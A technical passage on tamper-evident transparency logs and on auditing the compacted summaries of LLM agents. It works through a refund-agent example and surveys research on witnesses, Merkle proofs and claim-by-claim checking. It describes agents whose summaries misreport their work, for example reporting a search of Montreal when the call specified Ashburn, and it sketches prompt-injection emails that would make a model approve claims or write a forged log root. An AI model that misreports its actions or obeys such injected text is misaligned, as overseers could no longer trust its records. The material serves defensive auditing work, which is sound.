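Older log servers computed each proof on request. Newer ones divide the tree's hashes into blocks called tiles and publish them as ordinary files. A reader downloads the tiles it needs and computes the proof itself. A full tile never changes, so web servers can easily store and copy it.

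Sigstore, a project for signing software releases, moved its public log Rekor to this design to lower running costs and simplify maintenance, according to its *Rekor v2 GA*. Certificate logs are making a similar move from Trillian, Google's older log software, to TesseraCT. transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT* describes the new software as an alpha release, with witness support still planned. IPng, a network operator that runs certificate logs, retired one on 8 September 2025 after a bug in TesseraCT put incorrect data at two positions in the tree.

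The IETF's Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) working group is extending the approach to other kinds of records. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which a producer signs a statement and registers it with a transparency service. The service adds the statement to a log and returns a signed confirmation, which SCITT calls a receipt. This receipt isn't evidence that a tool call took place.

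The architecture became RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, in June 2026. As of November 2026, the specification of how programs communicate with a transparency service was with the RFC Editor, the last stage before publication, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. In December, reviewers were due to consider one format for the confirmations. More than a dozen related drafts concern AI agents, on topics such as action records, approvals and evidence of whole runs. These are individual proposals with no more official standing than Sharif's log format, and nobody knows which will last.

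### Publishing checkpoints from a private log

Anyone can download a certificate log, but the shop can't publish its customers' refunds. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), another of the individual drafts, describes a log whose records stay with their producer, who shares only checkpoints. Each checkpoint contains the log's size and commitment, the previous checkpoint's size and commitment, and the time of issue. The commitment comes from a Merkle Mountain Range, a variant of the Merkle tree that consists of a row of complete trees. For six records, there is one tree over R0 to R3 and another over R4 and R5. Adding records never changes a tree that is already complete.

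A checkpoint reveals only how large the log is and how fast it grows. A competitor could infer from this how many refunds the shop handles, so Mih allows padding the log with empty entries. Inclusion proofs can reveal more. The proof for R5 includes the hash of R4, which the bank could use to check guesses about R4's contents, so each record needs its own random value.

Mih also sets rules for what the producer may claim:

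- It must declare the longest interval between checkpoints.
- It must name the witnesses it relies on, and a witness it runs itself doesn't count.
- It may not present records added since the last witnessed checkpoint as witnessed.
- If a new checkpoint doesn't extend the last one a witness accepted, the witness must refuse it and treat the failure as evidence that the log has changed.

Ayer's list suggests that such failures will often be accidental. The witness should still refuse, because it can't distinguish a bad backup from a forgery, but the shop's auditor should look for a fault before accusing anyone.

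Choosing a witness is harder than running the software. The table compares some candidates for the refund agent's log.

| Outside party | What it can confirm | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the shop | Each checkpoint extends the last one it accepted | The shop pays it and can replace it |
| Payment provider | The same | It may be a party to a dispute about a refund |
| Another shop, as a mutual service | The same | The two shops may collude |
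| Public witness network | The same | Production services were still in preparation |
| Timestamping service | The checkpoint existed at a certain time | It doesn't compare checkpoints |
| Public blockchain | The order of the roots published under one account | Readers must check the log's growth themselves |

The auditor and the payment provider would be a reasonable choice of witnesses, because they have little reason to help each other deceive the bank. Neither would see any records, so, as Mih notes, a witness can't look up a missing one. If the shop loses or withholds R5, the witnesses can confirm only that the log once had a certain size and commitment.

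Public witnesses could serve many small organisations cheaply. Transparency.dev describes a staging service run by Google engineers, with a production witness in preparation. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* describes a staging witness that accepts 100 requests a second and has handled 50,000 logs in load tests. IPng's production witness has no launch date. The name of one witness list that IPng supports suggests that 40,000 logs would share those 100 requests a second, so each log could make one request every 400 seconds on average. An organisation with many agents should therefore put all their runs into one log instead of registering a new log for every run.

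### How often to publish

A record's timestamp can be false, but the record must have existed by the time a witness first signed a checkpoint covering it. Mih therefore puts the window for backdating at the interval between published checkpoints plus the witness's delay. With hourly checkpoints, someone could create R5 at 14:55 and date it 14:06. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, the window would be about ten minutes.

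For large payments, the harness could also publish a checkpoint covering the intent record and wait for the witnesses to sign it before sending the request to the payment provider. Nobody could then argue that the shop had made up the intent record after the payment. Each payment would take longer, and payments would stop whenever too few witnesses were online, so this would be excessive for a $90 refund.

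### What a public blockchain adds

Everyone who reads a blockchain sees the same list of published roots. If the shop publishes the root 749 from its account, it can't show the bank a chain with 687 in its place. The published root also stays on the chain if the shop goes out of business.

But unlike a witness, a blockchain that merely stores roots doesn't check that the log only grew. Readers must check that themselves, using proofs from the shop. The shop could also publish different roots from two accounts, one for the bank and one for the auditor. For the refund agent, two independent witnesses would provide most of the benefit.

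### The Agent Flight Recorder

The Agent Flight Recorder, a prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues, combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and a public blockchain. It separately records the action a model proposed, what the software ran and what changed as a result. It also records policy checks, human approval, the sources the agent had read, the versions of its code and any agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning because reasoning traces vary between model versions and providers may forbid logging them.

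Every 100 events, the recorder builds a Merkle tree with root Mₜ and links it to the previous batch:

Eₜ = H(Mₜ, Eₜ₋₁)

The scheme publishes Eₜ on the blockchain. An inclusion proof within a batch of 100 needs at most seven hashes, plus the previous batch's value, which is used to compute Eₜ. Proving that one published value extends a much earlier one requires the tree root of every batch in between, or 10,000 roots for a million events. With a single growing tree, the same proof would need at most 21 hashes.

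The tree also differs from the one in Certificate Transparency. If the number of events isn't a power of two, the prototype repeats the last leaf. A batch of R0, R1 and R2 therefore has the same root as a batch of R0, R1, R2 and R2, in which the agent seems to have refunded order 1041 twice. The sequence numbers would expose the copy, so this is more a risk for checking programs that ignore them than a flaw in the design. The Certificate Transparency rule avoids the problem.

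To test detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated a synthetic log of 10,000 events and applied each kind of tampering at ten positions, including the last two. They repeated the test as they added each layer of protection.

| Tampering | No hashes | Hash chain | Plus Merkle batches | Plus blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deletion | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
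| Reordering | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain missed changes to the last event because no later record contained that event's hash. The Merkle batches caught these changes because the recorder had already stored the leaf hashes when it sealed the batch.

These results are more favourable than those of a real break-in would be, because the simulated edits must have left the later hashes unchanged. An attacker who controlled the machine would recompute the chain and the tree, so only the published value would reveal the change. The last two columns would then differ in every row, not just the last row.

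The full system adds modest overhead. It stores 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log, and delays each event slightly. Sealing a batch and signing the blockchain transaction takes about 30 milliseconds more, but a production system could do this in the background. The overhead was also small on five real runs of a coding agent, though these contained only 38 events in total.

Publication costs depend on the blockchain and on how long the operator is willing to leave events unprotected. The figures below are for 100,000 events at one per second. They are based on computation measured on a test network and assumed fees, so they could change considerably. The cheaper network settles its transactions on Ethereum.

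| Events per batch | Unprotected time | Cheaper network | Ethereum itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The recorder can encrypt each event's contents with a separate key derived from a batch key. The shop could then give the bank the key to R5 without revealing R6. But anyone who obtains the batch key can read all 100 events. Deleting R5's key is also not enough to erase R5, because anyone with the batch key can recreate that key. The shop would have to re-encrypt the other 99 events, if it wanted to keep them, and then destroy the batch key.

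The links between batches show whether a batch is missing, but not whether an event never reached the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the tool gateway in a hardware-protected environment that can prove which software it is running. This would make a bypass harder, but they haven't built it.

### Why absence is harder to prove

An inclusion proof for R2 shows that the agent refunded order 1041, but not that it did so only once. A second refund could be recorded anywhere else in the log, and the hashes in the proof reveal nothing about the records beneath them.

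The simplest method is a full scan. The shop hands over all eight records, and the auditor recomputes the root, compares it with a witnessed checkpoint of size 8 and reads every record. If the root and size match, the shop can't have left any out. A computer can hash a million records quickly, but the auditor would see all of them, and most would be about other customers.

Checkpoints can reduce the number of records an auditor has to read. If an auditor holds the witnessed checkpoint of size 6 and wants to know whether the agent issued any refund after R5, they need to read only R6 and R7, because the consistency proof establishes that no other records were added after that checkpoint.

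An index built into the tree can reduce the reading further. Crosby and Wallach propose labelling each record with attributes and combining the labels up the tree, so that the hashes cover them too. For the refund agent, each node could include the number of refund calls beneath it. The count would be 2 at the node above R0 to R3, 1 at the node above R4 to R7, and 3 at the root. After opening R2, R3 and R5, the auditor would know that the other five records contain no refund calls. This relies on correct labels. If the harness labelled R7 as a message when it was really a refund, the search would miss it, so auditors would have to open some records at random to check the labels.

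The shop could also keep a second tree sorted by order number. If orders 1041 and 1057 are neighbours in it, no refund exists for any order between them. The shop must also prove that the sorted tree contains exactly the refunds in the main log. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* compares the two orderings. In a tree ordered by time, proving that a log only grew takes few hashes, but finding every value for one key can take as many steps as there are records. A tree ordered by key makes lookups short but proofs of growth long. The paper proposes a structure that keeps both proofs short but requires more work to add each record.

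An index covers only recorded actions, so it cannot prove that no others took place. IETF's *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), an individual draft about data access, therefore requires a second record of the activity from the data source itself. For refunds, the equivalent is the payment provider's ledger.

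## Compacting so that the summary can be checked later

An auditor can determine what happened in the refund run from the log, but must first find the records relevant to a claim. To check claim C, the auditor has to search the log for order 1057, because the summary doesn't cite any records. That search becomes tedious when the log has 10,000 records instead of eight. The harness can save the auditor this work when it compacts, while it still has the full history.

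### The procedure at compaction

1. The harness waits for running tool calls to finish. If one doesn't finish in time, the harness lists its result as unknown.
2. It takes a checkpoint of the log. In the refund run this has size 8 and root 749, so the summary covers R0 to R7.
3. It saves the exact text of the old context and computes its hash.
4. Code copies the identifiers, amounts and statuses from the records into the summary.
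5. The model writes the rest and puts a record number beside each claim.
6. Code rejects record numbers outside the range and lists what the summary leaves out.
7. The harness logs the compaction as a new record, R8, and takes another checkpoint.
8. It builds the new context from the system message, the user's messages word for word, and the summary.

Without the second checkpoint, the shop could later replace R8 and claim that the agent had worked from a better summary.

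Copying by code prevents a kind of error that Min and Chen (2026) describe in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*. In a failed run, an agent had to add up payments to its user's roommates. The summary gave $531.00 for one roommate, which didn't match the transactions the payment app had returned, and the agent used the wrong figure in its total.

OpenClaw already does some of this copying. In the version Min and Chen tested, code looks for identifiers in the last ten summarised messages and appends to the summary up to 12 that the model left out. If the summary still fails a check of its headings and identifiers, the harness prompts the model once more, and after a second failure it cancels the compaction. But claim C has the right order number and the wrong status, so a list of identifiers wouldn't have corrected it.

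Nor should the model alone decide which records to cite. It could cite R3 and R4 for the claim that the shop still owes the refund on order 1057, and both records would seem to support it. If code attaches every record with the same order number, R5 appears too. The refund summary then looks like this:

| Claim | Rewritten text | Records |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 requests were open. | R0 |
| B | Refund of 180 dollars on order 1041: success. | R2 |
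| C | Refund of 90 dollars on order 1057: timeout; lookup found no refund; second attempt succeeded. | R3, R4, R5 |
| D | A mail search for "chargeback" found 2 messages. | R6 |
| E | The refund limit is 200 dollars. | R1 |
| F | The agent told finance that 12 requests were pending. | R7 |

The original versions of E and F have no records to cite. The agent still needs a plan, which the model can write in a separate section labelled as its own so that nobody mistakes "read the chargeback emails next" for something that has happened.

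### Listing what the summary leaves out

The summary now has a claim for every record, but it still omits the order numbers of the 12 remaining requests, most of the refund policy and the text of the two emails. The agent can use a list of these gaps, with record numbers, to identify what it can fetch again.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose logging which identifiers and user constraints each compaction kept or dropped. Code can find identifiers by matching text, but they use a model to look for constraints because the summary may reword them. A fixed rule then blocks or repairs the summary if a constraint is missing. They also suggest collecting the constraints from the user's messages before the agent reads any outside text, so that a malicious email can't alter the list.

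Arcaeon, a vendor of logging tools, offers a package that issues "compaction receipts" and compares hashes to work out what a summariser dropped. This is reliable when each message is either kept unchanged or removed. When a model rewrites everything, no message is kept unchanged, so the harness has to compare identifiers and cited records instead.

### The compaction record

The compaction is itself an event that the log should contain. R8 could have these fields:

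| Field | Content of R8 |
|---|---|
| Range covered | R0 to R7 |
| Checkpoint | Size 8, root 749 |
| Old context | Hash and storage location |
| Summary | Hash and storage location |
| Previous summary | None |
| Model and prompt | Model version, settings, hash of the full prompt |
| Left out | 12 order numbers (R0), most of the policy (R1), text of 2 emails (R6) |
| Checks | Record numbers valid (by code); user's instructions kept (by a model) |

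The harness, not the model, produces R8 and every other record. Shah and Kathrotia label each check by whether code or a model runs it. This helps an auditor decide which checks to repeat, since text in the history can mislead a model but not a string comparison.

The old context needs its own hash because it may differ from the log. If the harness had already cleared the result of R1 to save space, the 200-dollar limit was not in the context the model summarised. An auditor with only the log would blame the model for omitting the limit.

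The software version isn't enough to identify the summary prompt. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) reconstructs eight versions of the prompt from a single release of Claude Code, 2.1.312. A remote configuration selects which version is used, and two of the eight limit the summary to 2,000 words. Two runs of the same release could therefore produce quite different summaries.

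Record numbers also help with text from untrusted sources. Suppose the harness labels each record by how trusted its source is, and gives the summary the lowest label among its inputs. Shah and Kathrotia point out that one untrusted result then makes the whole summary untrusted. In the refund run, the two emails found by R6 would do this. If each claim has a record number beside it, only claim D needs the lower label.

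### Keeping the checkpoint out of the model's hands

The harness should store the checkpoint and insert it into the new context, so that the model never has to copy it. If the model miscopied 749 as 794, an intact log would look altered, and instructions hidden in an email could make the model write the root of a forged log. The agent doesn't need to compute hashes, because when it asks for R5, the harness can check the inclusion proof against its stored checkpoint and return the record.

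Where the summary is placed also matters. When OpenClaw compacts a second time, it gives the model the previous summary inside a user message, which could make a claim like E easier to mistake for the user's own words. Hermes, another agent, puts a notice before each summary to treat it as "background reference, NOT as active instructions".

### Making each summary from the records

Most agents build each summary on the one before. If sₙ is the n-th summary, they compute

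sₙ = f(sₙ₋₁, new records)

instead of

sₙ = f(all records).

If s₁ lacks R5, no later summary in the first scheme can recover it. In the second scheme, a mistake in s₁ does not affect s₂.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) finds the first scheme in Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Goose and Cursor, and attributes its use to cost. In its example, Claude Fable 5 reads a history of 800,000 tokens and writes a summary of 100,000. At $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, this costs $13, and the writing alone takes about 26 minutes.

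That calculation is a reason not to make a new summary for every query. The harness needs one only when it compacts, and most summaries are far shorter. A 3,000-token summary, about the length Cim and colleagues measured for their longest inputs, would take 46 seconds and cost 15 cents to write. Reading the history would still cost $8, or less if the provider has it cached.

The harness can avoid most of this work too. Code can rebuild the facts about payments from the log without a model. For the rest, the model can summarise only the records since the last compaction, while the harness keeps the earlier text and its record numbers unchanged, so no claim goes through a model twice. When the accumulated text becomes too long, the harness should have the model write a new summary from the records.

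### Clearing results, or showing a view of the log

A harness can also shorten the context without having a model rewrite it. Shah and Kathrotia cite an earlier study on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, in which replacing old results with placeholders solved as many problems as summarising them did, at lower cost. For a refund agent, the placeholder must keep the status and record number so that the agent can tell R3 from R5.

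A more thorough version treats the log as the authoritative history and the context as a view generated from it. IdeaHorizon's *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes such a system for research agents that work for tens of hours. The harness appends every tool result to a log word for word. When the context grows too large, it replaces results with placeholders according to fixed rules:

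- Results of calls that the agent can safely repeat go first, then logged successes, then logged failures, each group from oldest to newest.
- A failure that isn't in the log stays, because the agent would otherwise think it had never tried.
- A result with no way to recover it stays.
- The call itself always stays, paired with its result or placeholder.

If the agent repeats a call with the same arguments, the new result replaces the old one in the context, so rereading a file a hundred times takes no more space than reading it once. This works well for files, but R5 has the same order and amount as R3, so R5's success would replace R3's timeout, and the agent would no longer see that the provider might have paid twice. If each payment request includes a unique reference in its arguments, the two calls count as different and both results stay in the context.

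*Research-Native by Construction* reports no benchmark and presents its two completed projects only as illustrations. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) provides better measurements of a related design. Its agent labels each stretch of work as exploration or action and names the exploration an action relied on. Fixed rules then remove completed actions first, on the grounds that a file edit persists on disk. The rules never remove user messages.

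Semenov and Dorofeev ran GPT-5.4 through the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one session, with a limit of 80,000 tokens. It solved 68.25% of them on average, against 68.40% when each task had a fresh session. But the tasks don't depend on one another, so the agent lost little by forgetting the earlier ones. With a limit of about 50,000 tokens, accuracy stayed about the same, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent explored the same code again.

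The refund agent should clear the results of reads and always keep one line for each payment or message, with its status and record number. Removing actions first would be a poor rule. A refund stays in the provider's ledger, but the agent won't check the ledger if nothing in its context shows that it made the payment.

*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that selects blocks of stored messages when a new user request arrives. The selection needs no extra model call, keeps tool calls together with their results, and stays fixed until the agent has answered that request. The refund run has only one request, so this method would not shorten it.

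| Method | What the agent reads | How an auditor checks it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary with record numbers | Copied facts and the model's own text | Compare each claim with its records | The model may misread or omit a record |
| Clearing old results | All calls, with placeholders for old results | Compare the calls with the log and fetch the cleared results | The context still grows with every call |
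| View of the log | Selected records, word for word | Confirm that each entry matches the log | The rules may hide the record that matters |

Tirmazi and colleagues prove that for some sets of questions, keeping a selection of the original items takes more space than writing a free summary, by a factor that grows logarithmically with the size of the problem. A practical design for the shop would generate the payment history as a view of the log and use a model's summary for everything else.

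### When outsiders can't read the compacted history

If a provider returns an encrypted item, as OpenAI's compaction service does, the harness can still log the range, the old context and the item's hash. These prove which item the agent received. But because the harness can't read the item, it can't attach record numbers to the item's claims, list what the item leaves out, or remove a false approval. A reviewer could only compare the agent's later actions with the log.

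Questioning the model after compaction can reveal some of what was lost. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a context with a list of 15,000 items and told it that the result would be used only to check whether an item was on the list. The answers based on the compacted context were hardly better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure built for such questions, made far fewer errors at the same size. The test doesn't require reading the summary, so although Anthropic's summaries are readable, it would also work on an encrypted one. It can show that the model no longer knows about R5, but not what else the summary might lead the model to do.

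The harness can also place its own payment history beside the encrypted item. The agent then has at least one statement about order 1057 that the shop can read and check, even if the encrypted text contradicts it.

### Comparing the summary with the agent's next steps

The harness can test a summary before it drops the old context, but this is uncommon. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) surveyed the source code of coding agents and found only one, Gemini CLI, that checks its own compaction. The check takes an extra model call each time.

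*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) checks the summary against the agent's own next steps. While one process writes the summary, the agent continues working from the full context. The summary can't influence those steps, so they show what information the agent needs. A judge model then scores the summary on whether it contains the facts the agent used and supports the same plan. If the score is below 7 out of 10, the system repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

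Slipstream's tests used two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, on SWE-bench Verified and on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches. Accuracy was 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary compaction on SWE-bench Verified, and 1.3 to 4.6 points higher on BrowseComp. Tasks also finished 11.3% to 39.7% sooner, because the agent didn't have to wait for the summary. Running the two processes side by side without the judge saved time but didn't improve accuracy, so the accuracy gain came from the judge's check.

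The judge rejected few summaries, at most 8.5% on the coding tasks and 3.5% on the searches. Even judges with 2 or 3 billion parameters kept most of the benefit. But the coding agents compacted at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, far below the usual thresholds, so the gains may differ for larger models with longer contexts.

About 90% of the failures were omissions, so it helps that the agent's next steps show which missing facts matter. But the agent completed an average of only 3.7 steps during a compaction in the coding tasks, and 2.1 in the searches. On the coding tasks, 88% of the errors that affected the agent's behaviour first appeared within three steps. Slipstream misses errors that first appear after the switch.

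Claim C could be one of them. If the agent spends its next three steps reading the chargeback emails, nothing in those steps concerns order 1057, so the judge has little reason to object. An instruction to ask before deleting has the same problem if the first deletion comes an hour later. The harness must also start compacting before the window is full, because the agent needs room for these extra steps.

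### Removing entries without a source

Min and Chen address the opposite problem, entries that the summarising model added. They collected 29 compaction prompts from the official repositories and documentation of widely used agent systems. Of these, 21 ask for decisions or next steps, so the model has to interpret the work as well as report it.

To see what such prompts produce, they had GPT-5.6 Luna work through 90 tasks three times each in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications, with OpenClaw's summary prompt. They then used Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, to judge whether each summary entry had a source in a tool result or the previous summary.

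| Section of the summary | Entries | Without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

These shares are upper limits, because Jev tends to reject entries that do have a source. The figure for user requests is high partly because the user's instruction didn't count as a source.

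The unsupported entries affected the agent's actions. After excluding nine failures on a faulty task, Min and Chen had models trace the other 35 failed runs. In 29 of them, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry. Tool results supported only 4 of those entries and contradicted 3. In one case, a user wanted to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary described this as sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including those the friend hadn't asked for.

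The proposed remedy, Source-Judged Compaction, splits each summary into entries and retrieves related passages from the tool results. Jev scores every entry, and the harness deletes those below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. It repeats this at every compaction because the summarising model keeps producing new unsupported entries. Each summary contained about four unsupported decisions and to-dos, and only about a fifth of these carried over to the next summary.

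Min and Chen tested the method on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Ordinary summary | Filtered summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
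| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

Average success also rose in three of the four settings, by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points, and fell by 1.0 in the fourth. The judge cost less than $0.002 per task. Using the summarising model as its own judge gave worse results than using no filter in three settings.

The filter checks whether an entry has a source, not whether it is correct. In a sample of decisions and to-dos, 92.2% of those with a source were correct, compared with 90.6% of those without one. Jev rejected more than a third of the sampled entries that had a source. On one task, the filter deleted a useful note about who should receive a text message, and MiniMax-M3 then failed two of its three runs.

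Accepting the previous summary as a source also lets a false entry that passes once serve as its own evidence at the next compaction. Checking every entry against the original records would prevent this. The shop would also have to count the user's messages as sources, because otherwise the filter could delete a genuine approval in a longer conversation. Min and Chen didn't test this, and the only instruction in their benchmarks stayed visible throughout.

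The filter would probably delete claim F from the original refund summary, because no record contains a reply from finance. Claim E might pass, since the 200-dollar figure comes from R1. Claim C would very likely stay, because the order number and the timeout both come from R3, and a filter that only deletes entries can't add R5.

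## Checking a summary claim by claim

A record number beside a claim shows where to look, but a checker still has to compare the claim with the record. The checker can be part of the harness and run before the agent continues, or it can be an auditor's program that runs weeks later. It shouldn't be the working model, which wrote the summary and may repeat its own mistake.

### The procedure

The checker:

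1. gets the log's latest checkpoint from a source other than the summary
2. verifies that the log extends the last checkpoint it accepted
3. confirms that it has the summary the agent actually used
4. splits the summary into claims that each state one thing
5. classifies each claim by type
6. fetches the records that bear on the claim and verifies that they are in the log
7. compares exact claims with the records by code, and gives the others to a separate model that sees only the claim and the records
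8. returns one of four verdicts: supported, contradicted, no record found, or not checkable
9. corrects the summary and logs the check.

If the proof in step 2 fails, the checker should stop there, because verdicts based on doubtful records are worthless.

The verifier must get the checkpoint from an independent source, because anyone who can influence the summary could otherwise supply the root of a forged log. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a scheme for deciding whether an agent has broken a promise to its user. Each checkpoint contains the session's identifier, the number of records n and a hash of the first n records. The user keeps the newest signed checkpoint, and the software regularly publishes others on a blockchain for users who keep none. In a dispute, the verifier checks the records it receives against the user's checkpoint and every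 published one. Because the scheme uses one hash for all n records instead of a Merkle root, the verifier needs all of them even if the dispute concerns a single call.

For the refund agent, the checker might already hold the witnessed checkpoint of size 6. It asks a witness for the latest checkpoint, which has size 9 because it also covers the compaction record R8. After verifying the consistency proof, the checker hashes the summary and compares it with the hash in R8, so the shop can't substitute a better summary.

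### Splitting the summary into claims

Claim C makes two statements in one sentence. The first, that the refund for order 1057 timed out, agrees with R3. The second, that the agent must still issue the refund, implies that no refund for order 1057 has succeeded. A checker that compared the whole sentence with R3 would find a matching order number and status, and might accept the claim.

Each part must also make sense on its own. The checker can't check "The agent must still issue it" without replacing "it" with the refund for order 1057. The checker must also note the time each part refers to. Claim A is that 14 requests were open, which was true at R0. The agent had completed two refunds by the time of the summary, so "14 requests are open" would be wrong.

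If a summary is already a list, code can split it into claims, as Min and Chen's filter does. Splitting other text requires a model, which may drop or reword a claim. To guard against this, each claim should include a pointer to the passage it came from, and code should report any sentence that no claim points to.

The type of a claim determines which records the checker needs.

| Type | Example | Records needed | Comparison |
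|---|---|---|---|
| A call happened | The agent searched the mailbox. | R6 | Code |
| Arguments | The refund on order 1041 was for 180 dollars. | R2 | Code |
| Result | The second refund on order 1057 succeeded. | R5 | Code |
| Count | The agent completed two refunds. | Every refund call in the range | Code |
| Order | The lookup came before the second refund. | R4 and R5 | Code, by sequence number |
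| Absence | The agent never emailed a customer. | Every record in the range | Code, if the fields are exact |
| Inference | The first refund on order 1057 probably never went through. | R3 and R4 | Model |

Some counts are as hard to check as claims that something didn't happen. The 14 in claim A is part of a single result, so R0 is enough to check it. But "the agent completed two refunds" also means that it didn't complete a third, and the checker can confirm that only by looking at every record.

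*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a real deployment in which an agent reported searching the Montreal region, but the call it had sent specified Ashburn. To catch such errors, a script compares the agent's account with tool calls captured by separate programs, in logs the agent can't write to. The script checks what the agent did, but the only record of the agent's intentions and inferences is its own account.

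*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a system that grades finished agent runs. SAURON uses a finer division, with twelve types of evidence, each with a rule about acceptable sources. For example, a claim about the order of events must cite exactly two different events, and a claim that two sources disagree must cite both. SAURON rejects a claim with the wrong kind of source before comparing anything.

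### Comparing by code or by a separate model

For an exact claim, code puts the claim and the record in the same form, so that "180 dollars" matches 180.00, and then compares the fields. A match should count only if the claim states exactly what the code tested. If a claim says that the refund on order 1041 succeeded because the item was faulty, the status in R2 confirms the success but not the reason.

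Checking an inference or a paraphrase requires a model. SAURON makes a separate model call that contains only the claim and the cited source, so the reasoning that produced the claim can't influence the check. The model checks whether the source fully supports the claim. It may accept different wording, but not added facts, causes or generalisations such as "always".

This narrow view works only if the model gets every relevant record, so here too code should select the records by order number instead of relying on the summary's citations.

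The model's answer can also vary between runs. Min and Chen sent the same 40 requests, covering 1,598 summary entries, to two judges five times each. The summarising model changed its answer on 8.6% of the entries, and the dedicated judge, Jev, on 2.1%. For an important claim, the checker could ask more than once and refer the claim for human review if the answers differ.

Prompt injection can affect the checker too, for example if an email that R6 found contains an instruction to approve every claim about chargebacks. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that such text can still sway a model that sees only the claim and its source. Where possible, the checker should pass on only the fields it needs. Code can check claim D using the number of messages that R6 found, so no model has to read the emails.

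### The four verdicts

"Supported" means the claim matches the records. "Contradicted" means at least one record is incompatible with the claim. "No record found" means the claim describes something the log should contain, but a search of the whole range found nothing. "Not checkable" means no record of a tool call could settle the claim.

Suppose the summary says the agent emailed both customers, but the log contains only one message, the one to finance. The claim is false if the harness records every call, but it may be true if the agent can also send mail by an unrecorded route. "No record found" is the right verdict because it allows for both possibilities.

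*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar set of verdicts for research agents: supported, unsupported, contradicted, and needs human review. In its worked example, a paper claims a larger improvement in accuracy than the experiment log shows, and the verdict is "unsupported". Under the definitions above, the verdict would be "contradicted", which is more useful because the log also contains the correct figure.

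A checker may run out of time before it finishes. When SAURON reaches its budget, it marks the remaining criteria as unmet and notes that evidence is missing. A summary checker should instead list any claims it didn't reach as "unchecked", because "no record found" would lead readers to think it had completed the search.

### Checking claims A to F

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: 14 requests were open. | R0 returned 14. | Supported |
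| B: The agent refunded 180 dollars on order 1041. | R2 has this order and amount, with the status "success". | Supported |
| C: The refund for order 1057 timed out, and the agent must still issue it. | R3 timed out, but R5 succeeded. | Contradicted |
| D: There were no chargeback emails. | R6 found 2 messages. | Contradicted |
| E: The user approved refunds above 200 dollars. | No tool call contains an approval. | No record found |
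| F: Finance is content with the pace. | R7 is a message to finance, and no record contains a reply. | Not checkable |

Code can check the first four claims without a model. For C, it collects R3, R4 and R5 by order number and finds a successful refund. The first half of C is true, but a claim with several parts should get the worst verdict that any part receives, because the agent will act on the whole claim.

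For claim E, the checker points to the user's messages, which the harness stores in its own log. Claim F describes what people think, and even a friendly reply would show only what finance wrote. If F had said that finance replied with approval, the checker could have searched for the reply and returned "no record found".

Checking each claim can't reveal an event that no claim mentions. If the summary had left out order 1057, claims A and B would still pass, and nothing would lead the checker to R5. The checker should therefore also go through the payments and messages in the log and look for a claim about each. The original summary mentions R2 and R3, but not the successful refund in R5 or the message in R7.

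The checker then corrects C and D by copying the facts from the records. The harness logs the result as R9, which contains the hashes of the original and corrected summaries, the checkpoint, the verdict and records for each claim, and the versions of the code and model that made the comparison. Yin and colleagues recommend keeping the old claim and adding the verdict and correction as new entries. An auditor can then see that the agent worked from the false claim C between R8 and R9, which could explain a second refund in that period.

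### Why a true claim D would need the whole range

If R6 had found no messages, the checker would have to support claim D instead of contradicting it, which takes far more evidence. Any record showing a chargeback email would contradict D, so the checker would have to confirm that none of the records from R0 to R7 shows one. The list of refund requests in R0, for instance, might include a customer's email saying that the bank had already started a chargeback.

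The checker therefore reads all eight records and uses the checkpoint to confirm that none is missing. A random sample isn't enough, because if one record out of n contradicts the claim, a checker that reads m records misses that one with probability 1 − m/n. If it read 1,000 records out of 10,000, it would have a 90% chance of missing the exception.

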